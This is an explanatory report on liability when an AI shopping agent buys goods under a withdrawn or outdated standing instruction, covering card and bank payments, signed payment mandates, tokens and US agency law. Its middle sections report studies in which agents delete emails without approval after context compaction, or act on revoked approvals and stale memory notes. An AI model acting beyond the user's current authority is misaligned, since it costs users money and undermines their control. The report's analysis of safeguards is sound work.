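# Who bears the loss when an AI agent acts on outdated instructions

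## The problem, the parties and a running example

An AI agent is software that takes actions for a user, such as sending email or buying things, without the user approving each step. Users can give an agent a standing instruction, which it is meant to carry out repeatedly or at a later time without being told again. The instruction becomes outdated if the user withdraws or replaces it, or if her circumstances change so that she would no longer give it. If the agent still acts on it and spends money on something the user no longer wants, the loss can fall on the user, her bank, the merchant, or the provider, the company that runs the agent and offers it to her.

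The United States has little law written for this case. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group of retail banks, reported in January that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on AI agents in consumer payments. The answer therefore has to come from older rules on agency, bank transfers and cards, from the card networks' private rules, and from contracts. Lawyers also use "agent" to mean a person or company that the law treats as acting for another. It is still disputed whether software, or the provider behind it, can be an agent in this sense.

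### What agents buy today

The personal agents of late 2026 differ a good deal in how often they stop to ask. According to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's Dots can browse, send email and make purchases unprompted, within the accounts the user has connected. In early December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month and brought them to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) describes a user giving a Dot a goal and setting boundaries on what it may do alone. The Dot then works in the background until it needs attention or more detail.

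Meta's rival agent, Muse, topped Apple's App Store in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Stripe says the user approves the total of every purchase in the chat, and Muse then pays with a method saved in Link or with a virtual card that works only for that purchase. Meta reserves such prompts for actions that are hard to undo. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports Meta's reasoning that people who are prompted at every step learn to approve everything.

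Alexa for Shopping, Amazon's assistant, does some of each. It can restock pet food on a schedule, but Amazon describes the result as a filled cart that the customer still has to review and check out. It can also complete a purchase by itself, using the customer's default payment method, when the price falls to a target the customer has set. Volvoikar (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping can now auto-buy items when prices drop*, notes that the customer can cancel such an order within 24 hours. The same article contrasts the scheduled cart with Subscribe and Save, Amazon's older repeat-delivery service, which ships without review and sometimes sends people things they don't need. Stale orders therefore predate AI agents, though a subscription at least limits the customer to one seller and one product.

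The trend is towards fewer human checks on what agents do. Visa put its payment system inside ChatGPT in June 2026, with spending limits, approval steps and approved merchants as safeguards. *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reports that Visa expects a person to approve most purchases at first. But Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, imagined an agent asking a user who has already approved a thousand purchases, "Do you want me to just not check?" A user who answers yes has given an instruction that the agent will carry out without further approval.

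### Dana's order

Suppose that on 1 March a user, Dana, tells her AI agent to buy her dog's prescription food every month from one shop, for up to $200 each time. The agent does so in March, April and May, and the dog eats the food. On 8 June the vet changes the dog's diet. On 14 June the agent buys the old food for $180, and the shop refuses to take it back.

If the agent had asked Dana on 14 June and she had tapped "approve" out of habit, she would have given new authorisation for the purchase, and her complaint would be about her own inattention. In the example nobody asks her, and in at least some versions the last thing she said to the agent about buying dog food is what she said on 1 March.

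When Dana pays by card, five other parties are involved in the purchase. The provider runs the agent. The shop is the merchant. The merchant's bank, called the acquirer, collects card payments for the shop. A card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages and money between banks and writes the rules they follow. The issuer is the bank that issued her card. The Consumer Bankers Association's list of participants also includes payment processors, digital wallets and the data companies that connect apps to bank accounts, but the $180 payment can go through without most of them.

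One company may also fill two of these roles. When Alexa for Shopping buys from Amazon's own store, the provider and the merchant are the same business, so a customer who tells the assistant to stop has arguably told the merchant too. In Dana's case, the provider and the merchant are separate companies.

### Following the $180

If the agent pays by credit card, it submits the card details, or a token in their place, at the shop's checkout. The shop sends a request to its bank, which passes it through the card network to the issuer. The issuer checks that the card is active, that Dana has enough credit left and that nothing looks like fraud, then sends its approval back the same way within seconds. The shop ships the food. The issuer then pays through the network, the shop's bank credits the shop with $180 less fees, and the issuer adds $180 to Dana's bill. Dana bears the loss unless someone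 takes further action.

To shift the loss, she has to dispute the charge. *The Next AI Frontier*, an analysis by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes what happens when a cardholder reports a payment as unauthorised, a term whose legal meaning is much narrower than "unwanted". The issuer generally refunds the cardholder and bears the cost at first. It may then use a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment under network rules, to move the loss to the merchant's bank and through it to the merchant. The merchant can contest the chargeback with sufficient evidence that the transaction was properly authorised and authenticated.

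In the United States, debits from a bank account like Dana's usually run over the automated clearing house (ACH), a network that passes batches of transfers between banks. Dana gives the shop permission to collect from her account. Each month the shop's bank sends a debit request, and her own bank takes the $180 out of her balance. A credit card user can contest a charge before paying the bill, but Dana has to ask for money that has already left her account. The Consumer Bankers Association rates the clarity of liability as high on the card networks and medium on ACH, and describes chargeback rights on ACH as limited. With a debit card, the request travels over a card network, but the money still comes out of the bank account.

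Newer payment methods could leave Dana worse off than either. The same white paper describes x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets software pay in stablecoins, digital tokens whose value tracks a currency such as the dollar. These payments settle immediately and cannot be reversed, so she would bear the loss unless someone chose to repay her.

Neither the card route nor the bank route reaches the provider, the company whose software placed the order. A chargeback can move the loss from Dana's issuer back to the shop, but moving it to the provider takes a contract term or a lawsuit. Participants at the symposium behind the white paper doubted that many consumers would bring small claims against providers, given the cost and the arbitration clauses in most online terms. They also expected users to turn to their banks first when an agent's purchase goes wrong. That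 expectation is plausible because US consumer law already directs people to their bank about payments they did not authorise, though banks have an interest in saying so because they would like others to share the cost. Some banks have begun adding terms about AI agents to their customer contracts.

### Five versions of the story

The vet changed the diet six days before the purchase. What Dana did in those six days varies:

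- **Version A:** on 8 June she told the agent to stop.
- **Version B:** on 8 June she told only her bank that the payments must stop.
- **Version C:** on 8 June she told only the shop.
- **Version D:** she told nobody.
- **Version E:** she told nobody, but since 8 June the vet's email about the new diet had lain in a mailbox that the agent reads.

In versions A, B and C, Dana attempted a revocation, a withdrawal of her permission to act, but only one party heard it. In version A, the shop and the bank both handled an order that looked like the three before it. In version B, the agent kept following the instruction because it had no information that Dana had withdrawn it. Dana's actions in B and C were also reasonable, since a person who wants to stop a payment may sensibly ring the bank that makes it or the shop that takes it.

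Version E is realistic with current products. Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, points out that Muse and Dots can both access a user's email, logins and calendar, and PPC Land reports that a Muse user can let the agent read email without letting it send any. Even with access to the mailbox, the agent may never have opened the vet's message, or may have opened it while looking for something else and not connected it with the monthly order.

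The five versions differ in notice, the legal term for what a party knows, has reason to know, or has properly heard from someone entitled to tell it. Many of the rules on who pays depend on notice, and they differ on whose notice counts.

### Outdated instructions and other errors

Agents can waste a user's money in several ways, most of which have little to do with the passage of time. Small changes to Dana's story show how they differ.

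| What went wrong | On Dana's facts | Did the purchase match her instruction? | Did she want it on 14 June? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated instruction | The agent buys the old food after the vet has changed the diet | Yes | No |
| Misread instruction | The agent buys the same brand's cat food | No | No, and she never had |
| Exceeded limit | The agent pays $240, or uses another shop | No | Not on those terms |
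| Hijacked agent | An intruder uses the agent to order goods for himself | She gave no such instruction | No |
| Regret | Dana finds the same food for $140 the next day | Yes | Yes |

Dana's case differs from ordinary regret because her needs changed before the purchase. If the vet had changed the diet on 15 June, after the sale, the agent would have bought what Dana wanted at the time, and she would be like any shopper whose needs change after buying. Version A is close to a different boundary, the one with malfunction. An agent that receives a plain "stop" and buys anyway has malfunctioned. But if Dana said only that the vet wanted to try something new, it is debatable whether she withdrew the order or was just sharing news about the dog.

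The Consumer Bankers Association's catalogue of errors covers many ways an agent's purchase can go wrong. An agent might take "five apples" to mean five pounds of them or buy from a type of merchant the user never allowed, and a fraudster might build a fake agent to steal card details. The catalogue has no separate entry for outdated instructions. The nearest is a line in a list of operational failures about agents that re-buy items "the consumer does not need yet, or at all". Version D fits awkwardly in that list, because the agent bought the right food from the right shop on schedule and $20 under the limit.

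The difference matters in practice because the industry is building its safeguards around proof of what the user authorised. Davis Wright Tremaine describes one of these safeguards, Google's Agent Payments Protocol. It produces payment mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user has allowed an AI agent to buy, within stated limits. One mandate records the instruction and another records the specific purchase, so that anyone can compare the two. If the agent misreads Dana's instruction or overspends, the comparison helps her. If her instruction is merely out of date, the two records agree, and the shop can produce them as evidence that she authorised the sale. In a sense she did, but she set the terms 105 days before the payment. The white paper calls a user's authorisation of an agent "prospective and conditional", since the user sets the terms in advance and takes no part at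 the moment of payment.

Visa's approach to disputes has the same gap. Forestell said Visa would ask, as it does for any transaction, whether the consumer really intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He allowed that things might change where "something happened in the middle that caused a problem". Dana intended the purchase on 1 March but not on 14 June, so the answer to the question about intent depends on which date it refers to. Her issuer may be unable to tell in any case, because a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports from a payments conference that November.

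Current opinions on who should pay are mostly about other kinds of error. A New York enforcement attorney on that panel would put the loss on AI providers when their software exceeds its instructions. That fits version A well enough but is hard to apply to version D, where the agent stayed within every instruction it had. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* quotes Aaron Painter, chief executive of Nametag, who described the opposite default: "If you authorize AI to act, the banks view it as your responsibility." Painter was speaking of agents that order the wrong item. His remark doesn't address whether Dana's authorisation was still in force on 14 June, or whether the party now relying on it had notice that it had ended.

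## How old instructions survive in agents and payment credentials

By June, there may be several copies of Dana's instruction of 1 March. One is in the conversation where she gave it. The agent may also have saved a note about the dog's food in its long-term memory, entered the order in a schedule, passed the job to a second agent that does the shopping, and stored a payment credential for the shop. When Dana says "stop" on 8 June, she adds a line to the conversation, but the other copies stay as they are until software updates or deletes them.

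### Corrections lost in a summary

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an agent that works for one user for months will exceed it. The vast majority of popular agents handle this through compaction, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). A model summarises the conversation so far, the software discards the original, and the agent continues from the summary. After compaction, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, warns users that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

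Summaries of an agent's conversation tend to keep the task and lose the conditions attached to it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but to delete nothing until the user said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the conversation was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, when the user's next message only prompted it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the user's condition in 28 of those 30. When the next message repeated the condition, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell to 13, so lost wording explains much of the problem but not all of it. In a wider test, the researchers inserted 15 sample conditions into long conversations. The summaries kept 17% of them on average, though most of the models writing the summaries were small.

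Larger models do better. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) extracted 269 requirements that users had stated before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them, but it lost 36.8% of instructions to leave something alone, compared with only 6.2% of requests for features. The researchers' explanation is that an agent can re-read its own files to recover what it is building, while a prohibition often exists only in the conversation. Losses also accumulate, because each summary draws on the one before. On a programming task with three rules against cheating, the summaries were missing about one rule after the first compaction and nearly two by the tenth.

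Neither study tested a correction to a standing purchase, so these rates don't apply directly to Dana. Still, "stop buying that food" is more like "don't touch that file" than a request for a feature. A summary that keeps the monthly order and drops the correction would leave the agent with a clear but wrong instruction. A fairly simple fix is to have a separate program collect the user's conditions and attach them to every summary. When Wang and colleagues did this, more than 90% of the conditions survived.

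### Memory that returns the old preference

Many agents also save notes between conversations and look up the relevant ones when a new task begins. The lookup usually favours notes that are worded like the task. An order for dog food will therefore match an old note about dog food, but the lookup may miss a newer message that makes the note wrong without mentioning dog food.

The benchmark *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one outdated without correcting it. In one, a user says he cycles to work every day, and months later mentions that he has broken his leg. The researchers placed each pair of remarks in a long chat history and asked three questions about each scenario, 1,200 in all. The best model tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% correctly. Its score depended heavily on how the question was asked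 and how directly the new fact affected the old one.

| Question put to Gemini 3.1 Pro | New fact about the same matter | New fact about a linked matter |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% |
| Makes an ordinary request that depends on the new fact | 71% | 55% |

The middle row is the most worrying for standing instructions. A scheduled order to "buy this month's food" makes sense only if the dog still eats it, just as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan makes sense only if the user still cycles. In version E, the vet's email is in a mailbox the agent reads, and the agent would have to notice unprompted that the email undermines the order. However, *STALE* scores answers to questions, not purchases, and several stronger models have come out since it appeared in May 2026.

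Adding a memory tool doesn't reliably help. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the five existing tools they tried. On ordinary requests, it retrieved the new fact about 68% of the time, but even when it did, 79% of the answers failed. The old and new notes were stored side by side, with nothing marking the old one as superseded. The researchers' own prototype identifies which older notes a new fact invalidates as soon as that fact arrives. With the same underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, it raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

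An agent can also fail by not checking a note's source. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave models six saved notes and let them look up the source records of only two before making a business decision. One note forbade reusing a certain discount, but a later record had lifted the ban. In the main run, six models followed the outdated note in 77.3% of 150 episodes. When Nakayashiki kept the limit at two records but made sure that one was the record behind the ban, decisions matched the current record in 145 of 150 episodes, up from 34.

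The outdated note in that experiment forbade something, whereas Dana's permits something. Agents allowed more lookups also checked the important note far more often. The way the models failed still seems relevant. They nearly always followed the update once they saw it, but they used their lookups elsewhere, probably because the note read as settled. Showing the date of the latest source record beside each note made little difference. A one-sentence rule to check notes that state a limit on a possible action worked as well as picking the right record for the models.

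### What models do with a plain correction

When the user states the change openly in the same conversation, current models mostly handle it. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, turned standard test problems into conversations in which a simulated user adds details, corrects earlier ones and switches tasks. On 200 school maths problems, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% after six such changes. That drop overstates the problem for Dana, because most of it came from switches to a different task. Two corrections alone lowered the model's score by only two points, and on a set of 50 software repairs it scored slightly higher with corrections than without them.

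Whether a model respects a withdrawn approval also depends on whether it learns of the change. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested five models on 18 tasks in which an approval, or a fact behind it, could change while the agent was working. The prompt stated which actions required authority. When no signal of the change arrived, all five models usually took the action they were no longer authorized to take, even when an available status check would have revealed the change. With a timely notice, the GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet models avoided nearly all such actions. The notice helped the two open-weight models, Qwen and Gemma, less.

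These results suggest that in version A, if Dana clearly tells a current agent to stop and it buys anyway, the more likely explanation is that her message never reached the process that placed the order. The model could have read the message and ignored it, but that is less likely.

### Schedules, sub-agents and orders in transit

A scheduled task can work from a saved copy of the original prompt. On the 14th of each month, the software may start a new session, insert the text Dana wrote on 1 March, and let the agent act on it. That session won't include anything she has since said in another conversation unless the software retrieves it or has updated the saved text.

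A main agent often hands part of a job to a sub-agent with its own context window, and a changed instruction sent to the main agent doesn't automatically reach the sub-agent. Delegation can also break spending limits. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a task limited to one item in which two sub-agents have separate allowances, so each can buy one. Requiring both to draw on a shared reservation before buying prevents the extra purchase.

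Stopping the agent may not be enough either. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a job that has already placed a message in another company's queue and reserved something there. The user's software then receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the credential and detects that the agent's process has ended. All three have really happened, but the other company's system can still complete the action because it had already accepted the message. Two common protocols for agents, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, treat cancellation as a request to stop and don't guarantee that all the underlying work has stopped.

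Zhu and Wang built a small test suite to show the difference. A scheduled action still went through in two runs that used only a cancellation, and in one that only retired the authority centrally. It was stopped when the receiving service also had a block in place. The suite's 17 test cases show how an action can go through despite an attempt to stop it, but they don't measure how often this happens with real shopping agents.

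Revoking permission may also come too late to stop a purchase. Suppose the agent submits the dog-food order on 14 June, the connection drops, and Dana revokes her permission before the agent tries again. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that revocation can block the retry while leaving it unclear whether the original request succeeded. Dana may believe she stopped the purchase in time and still receive the food.

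One response is to store permissions separately from the conversation. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) proposes a linked record of what the user has authorised, what the agent has learned from reliable sources, and what follows from either. When a permission is revoked, the system updates the affected parts of the record. In Dana's case, the schedule and the sub-agent would both have to check that record before buying, or her revocation would again reach only one copy.

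### How often users report the problem

There is little evidence on how common outdated instructions are in practice. The largest study of what goes wrong when people delegate to agents is *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026). It examined 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and found 6,623 reports of a failure, sorted into 23 categories. None is for outdated instructions. The nearest is "environment adaptation failure", in which an agent sticks to a plan after circumstances have changed, with 35 reports, or 0.5% of the total.

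That figure could be too high or too low. Some of the 35 reports probably concern technical changes during a task that have nothing to do with what the user wanted. But an agent that ignores a plain "stop", as in version A, would probably count as an "instruction violation", a category that makes up 13.0% of the reports and doesn't separate ignored withdrawals from other ignored instructions.

The sample is also a poor guide to shopping. Coding communities dominate it, and a coding job tends to last hours, while Dana's order has run for months. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many of the 73 experienced users in a follow-up survey had encountered it. Those surveyed generally expected the failures they judged most serious to be the hardest to notice. That would matter for Dana, because a routine $180 charge from a familiar shop is easy to overlook.

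### What a payment mandate proves

If an agent acts on an old instruction, whether the shop and the banks accept the payment depends on the credentials the agent presents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general design for such credentials. The user issues a signed credential that identifies the user and the AI agent and lists what the agent may do and within which limits. A website can then verify that it is dealing with an agent acting for a particular person, and that this person has granted the necessary permission.

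Google's Agent Payments Protocol applies the idea to shopping. In the version Google published in September 2025, a user who will not be present at the purchase signs an "intent mandate" in advance. The mandate describes what she wants in ordinary language, states whether she must confirm the cart, and has an expiry time. It can also list permitted shops and products. The shop signs a "cart mandate" that fixes the items and price of one order. The card network and the issuer receive a separate record, which shows that an agent took part and whether the user was present. Dana's intent mandate would name the food, the one shop and the $200 limit, and might run until the end of the year.

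A digital signature is a number computed from the exact text of a record and a secret key that only the signer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signer's key produced it and that nobody has altered the text since. Dana's signature is as valid on 14 June as it was on 1 March, because the check doesn't take into account the vet's advice or anything she said on 8 June. Protecting the record from changes therefore also preserves an instruction she no longer wants followed. South and colleagues call the ability to check that records remain unaltered "auditability". It would help if Dana and the shop later argued about what she authorised in March, but it does little to establish what she wanted in June.

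An expiry date helps only because it eventually forces someone to ask again whether the mandate still stands. Until then, the mandate passes every check on its own contents, even if Dana has withdrawn it. Someone has to consult information outside the mandate to learn of the withdrawal.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes how revocation usually works for signed credentials. An issuer signs the credential, a holder presents it, and a verifier checks it. A separate registry can record which credentials are no longer valid. For a mandate, Dana is the issuer (the signer, not a bank), the agent is the holder, and the shop or a payment company is the verifier. Her revocation has to reach the registry, and the verifier has to check the registry at each purchase. A verifier that relies on yesterday's copy will accept a mandate she withdrew this morning.

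Santos-Grueiro argues that the service carrying out an action should make this check at the last moment before the action becomes permanent. In one example, an agent prepares a software release and the owner then withdraws the only approval for it. The service confirms that the files and destination are unchanged and releases the software without authority. Checking the approval together with the release would have prevented this. In tests on a publishing task, a service that checked only the files accepted all twelve releases whose approval the owner had withdrawn, while one that also checked the approval accepted none. The extra check added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

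Speed is therefore no obstacle in principle, though payments involve more companies than a software release does. The larger limit is that such a check covers only the facts somebody has set it to cover. If Dana's mandate contains nothing about the dog's diet and she has told nobody of the change, her approval is still live on 14 June, and versions D and E would pass the check.

### Payment tokens and who must check them

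An agent that pays by card usually presents a token, a substitute number that the card network can match to the real card. Visa and Mastercard announced tokens for AI agents in April 2025. The network can tie such a token to one agent and limit how the token is used. Before passing a payment request to the issuer, the network checks that the token is active and that the payment is within the token's limits.

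The network thus checks the token's status, which depends on somebody having reported a change. If Dana tells only her agent to stop, the provider has to cancel the token or at least prevent the agent from using it. Cancelling the card may not be enough, because networks can move a token to the replacement card so that subscriptions continue. This is convenient for most customers but bad for one who replaced her card to stop an old order.

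Zhu and Wang note that revoking a credential under OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software access to accounts, invalidates that credential. Other credentials derived from it may survive, as may work that a service accepted while the original credential was still valid.

The route that a revocation takes differs in versions A, B and C:

| Version | Who hears Dana's "stop" | What must happen before the 14 June payment is blocked |
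|---|---|---|
| A | The agent | The provider removes the scheduled task and any sub-agent's copy, or cancels the token |
| B | Her bank | The bank recognises the agent's next payment as the one she meant and refuses it |
| C | The shop | The shop matches the agent's new order to her message and rejects it |

Version C is more complicated than cancelling a subscription because the agent places a new order each month, so the shop may have no standing order to delete. Unless the shop marks Dana's account, the 14 June order looks like one from a customer who has come back. Whether any of these messages also ends the agent's power to bind Dana is a separate legal question.

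### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between a user revoking an instruction and payments under it being blocked. It can last seconds if the revocation reaches a party that checks every payment. If the revocation gets lost, the window stays open until the credential expires or something else stops the payments.

Two quantities limit how much the agent can spend in that time. Let R be the amount that the mandate still allows at the moment of revocation, and S the most that the agent could spend before the block takes effect. Then:

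loss ≤ min(R, S)

R matters when the window is long or the agent can buy often, while S matters when the window is short or purchases are rare. The bound is on money spent, so refunds or resale of the goods would reduce the actual loss.

Suppose that communication fails completely in version A. Dana revokes on 8 June, but her revocation reaches neither the schedule nor the card network. The agent buys on the 14th of each month. Suppose also that the mandate, which limits each order to $200, allows $1,000 in total. If each of the three earlier orders cost $180, the agent has spent $540 and R is $460.

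If tokens last 24 hours, any token active when Dana said "stop" expires by 9 June. No order is due before then, so S and the bound are both zero.

A 90-day token issued on 1 March expires on 30 May. Suppose the agent renewed it that day without asking Dana. The new token runs until 28 August, so the exposure window is 81 days. Orders fall due on 14 June, 14 July and 14 August, so S is three times $200, or $600.

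| Token | Latest expiry | Orders due in the window | S | R | Most she can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour | 9 June | 0 | $0 | $460 | $0 |
| 90-day | 28 August | 3 | $600 | $460 | $460 |

At the usual price of $180, the long token would allow two more orders, for $360. A third would bring the total to $1,080, over the mandate's $1,000 limit. Dana's original instruction had no such limit. Without it, only the expiry date would limit the number of orders, and she could lose $540 at the usual price, or up to $600.

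The 24-hour token's short life protects Dana only if the party that issues the next token first checks that her instruction still stands. If the scheduled task can obtain a new token on 14 June merely by presenting the old mandate, the purchase goes through, and it can go through again every month until the mandate expires. Similarly, if renewing the 90-day token on 30 May had required Dana's approval and she had not given it, the agent would have had no valid token on 14 June.

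R is reliable only if the count behind it is accurate. If two sub-agents each have their own copy of the $460 allowance, together they could spend $920. S assumes that the agent keeps to its monthly schedule. An agent that malfunctions and orders every day could reach the mandate's total within the first week of a long window, so a total is worth setting even for a small recurring purchase.

In versions D and E there is no window, because Dana revokes nothing. The payments are unwanted from 8 June, but a faster revocation system would not stop them. They stop when the mandate reaches its limit or expiry date, when Dana notices the charges, or when the agent asks her whether she still wants the food. How often it should ask depends on how the interruptions compare with the losses they prevent.

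## When permission to act ends between user and agent

A payment credential that still works on 14 June shows only that nobody has blocked it. Whether the agent still had Dana's permission to buy is a question of agency law, the rules on when one person's acts count legally as another's. US courts developed these rules case by case. The usual summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which judges often follow although it isn't legislation. Lawyers call the person who gives the permission the principal. The rules would plainly apply if Dana's agent were a human assistant, so that case comes first.

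The legal term for the assistant's permission is actual authority. He has it if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what Dana has said or done towards him that she wants him to act that way. Her words of 1 March are evidence, and often very good evidence, of what she wants on 14 June, but he must still hold that reasonable belief on 14 June.

Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2024) reprints in full a companion rule on how the assistant should read her words. If he knows she means something particular by them, that meaning counts. Otherwise he should read them as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context, his duty of loyalty to her and any "circumstances of which the agent has notice".

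A long history of similar transactions doesn't establish what the principal wants. In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises-Nebraska*, from the same casebook, a son had signed medical papers for his elderly mother for about ten years. When she entered a nursing home, he signed the admission papers and an optional arbitration agreement. The court held that he had authority to sign what admission required, but not the arbitration agreement. The dispute was about the scope of his authority, not its age, but the court still asked what the mother had wanted done, and his ten years of signing for her didn't establish that.

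### How actual authority ends

The Restatement lists several events that end actual authority. Some take effect at once and others only on notice.

| Event | When the authority ends |
|---|---|
| The principal revokes it | When the legal agent has notice |
| The legal agent gives it up | When the principal has notice |
| An agreed end date or event arrives | At once, as agreed |
| Circumstances change so that the principal would no longer agree | When the legal agent should reasonably conclude this |
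| The principal dies | When the legal agent has notice |
| The principal loses legal capacity | When the legal agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found her incapable |
| The legal agent dies | At once |
| A company acting as legal agent closes or begins to wind up | At once, unless other law provides differently |
| A statute ends it | As the statute provides |

Dana can revoke the agent's authority even if she agreed not to. If a provider's terms required 30 days' notice to cancel a standing order, those terms couldn't keep the authority in force for the 30 days, though she might owe damages for breaking the agreement. The main exception, which doesn't apply to an order for dog food, is a power that someone holds as security, such as a lender's power to sell pledged property.

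The revocation has to go to the agent. In versions B and C, Dana told only her bank or only the shop, so her agent's actual authority continued until notice reached the agent.

Under the rule on changed circumstances, authority ends when events occur from which the legal agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent". This rule is harder to interpret than the rules on revocation and death because it has no separate sentence about notice. The better reading is that whether authority has ended depends on the information available to the legal agent. Someone could argue instead that authority ended the moment the vet changed the diet, regardless of who knew. That reading fits poorly with the rest of the rule, because nobody can reasonably draw a conclusion from facts they have no access to. It also conflicts with the definition of actual authority, which depends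 on what the legal agent reasonably believes.

Death and incapacity matter more for standing instructions than for single errands. If Dana died on 8 June, an assistant who hadn't heard would still have authority on 14 June. If she were unconscious in hospital for two weeks, his authority would continue even if he knew, because the loss of capacity isn't permanent. If a user's dementia worsens slowly, an old order could stay authorised for a long time.

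### Instructions that look outdated

These rules support the argument that a legal agent must not carry out an instruction it has reason to know is outdated. Its authority depends on what it can reasonably believe the principal wants now. Once it should conclude that the principal would no longer agree, that authority ends. Carrying out the old instruction would then breach the legal agent's duty to act only within its actual authority.

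DeMott (2015), who led the drafting of the Restatement, supports this reading in *Defining agency and its scope*. She describes a duty to interpret instructions "in light of the principal's present wishes". In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) notes that under the Restatement's official comments, the agent must decide what to do at the time it acts, even when the principal's language is detailed and clear. Kolt concludes that authority is a continuing process of interpretation and interaction, which may include a duty to ask the principal what she means.

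In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) describe a manager who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day, then picks up the phone. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx when other services cost $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl think he probably had authority to do so, given the urgency and the lack of detail. Now suppose that, on his way to the FedEx counter, he learns that the recipient has cancelled the meeting and no longer needs the document. The manager's instructions haven't changed, but he would find it hard to believe that she still wants to spend $150.

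The objection is that this invites disobedience. A legal agent also has a duty to follow all lawful instructions, and Dana's instruction was clear. DeMott's own account partly supports the objection, since she describes an agent as an extension of the principal, unlike some other fiduciaries, who take the principal's place and act in her best interests. An assistant who stops buying the dog food because he thinks another brand is healthier has replaced Dana's judgement with his own. If he is wrong to refuse, the dog may go hungry. Dana also can't rely on an assistant who reinterprets clear instructions whenever he has doubts.

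Much of the conflict disappears if the agent looks for evidence of what Dana wants rather than what would be good for her. An article criticising the brand is weak evidence of her wishes, but the vet's email is strong evidence because this is prescription food and most owners follow a vet's prescription. The inference could still be wrong, since Dana might have a second dog on the old diet or plan to use up the old food first. Asking her avoids both mistakes if there is time before the food runs out, though Kolt acknowledges that too many questions defeat the purpose of delegating.

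The law also protects an agent from changes of mind it couldn't have known about. DeMott writes that a principal's consent, "once manifested", "continues to lurk" and can bind her to later transactions even if she would by then prefer not to be bound. Desai and Riedl note that a principal who gives an agent wide discretion is still bound by reasonable uses of it, even if she later regrets granting it. Whether the principal is bound depends on what the agent could reasonably have concluded on 14 June.

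### Whether agency law applies to AI agents

So far Dana's agent has been a human assistant. Software fits the definition of agency less easily, because the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons. One agrees that the other will act for her and under her control, and the other agrees to do so. People have proposed three ways of dealing with this problem.

**The software is a tool.** In a textbook on agency law, Kleinberger (2011) writes that a computer program "cannot be an agent, even when serving an intermediary function". Desai and Riedl, writing about current AI agents, agree. They argue that software can't consent to a relationship and that the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter it as it would a person.

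On this view, the June order is Dana's own act, carried out with a tool. Her "stop" is more like pressing an off switch than revoking someone's authority, and if the switch fails, she has a complaint about a faulty product or service. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on tort law, likewise leaves pure tool use to the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings. It separately treats cases in which a person and an AI system plan together, comparing them to hiring an independent contractor.

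The tool view works well for a simple timer that places an order every month, but less well for a product that people buy because it can read their email and adapt to what it finds. Kolt distinguishes AI agents from "mere tools" because they can pursue open-ended tasks over long periods. An essay in Communications of the ACM goes further and proposes that the law treat sufficiently sophisticated programs as legal agents, to protect users and the people they deal with. But a program has no money of its own, so even if it were Dana's legal agent, she would have to seek compensation from a company.

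**The provider is the legal agent.** A company is a legal person, so it can agree to act for Dana, take her instructions and pay for its mistakes, using the software to do the work. This avoids the problem of consent, but the relationship must still have every element of agency. DeMott illustrates the control requirement with *Hollingsworth v. Perry*, a 2013 case about California's ban on same-sex marriage. The US Supreme Court held that the ballot measure's sponsors were not agents of the state, partly because they "answer to no one" and decided for themselves what to argue.

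Online services have faced similar claims. DeMott discusses *Johnson v. Priceline.com*, in which customers had bid for hotel rooms without choosing the hotel. Priceline accepted a bid only if it could get the room for less, and it kept the difference. The customers argued that Priceline was their agent and should have told them it was keeping the difference. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claim in 2013. Dana has a better argument for control than these customers, who could only name a price and wait, because she can change her instructions or stop the service at any time.

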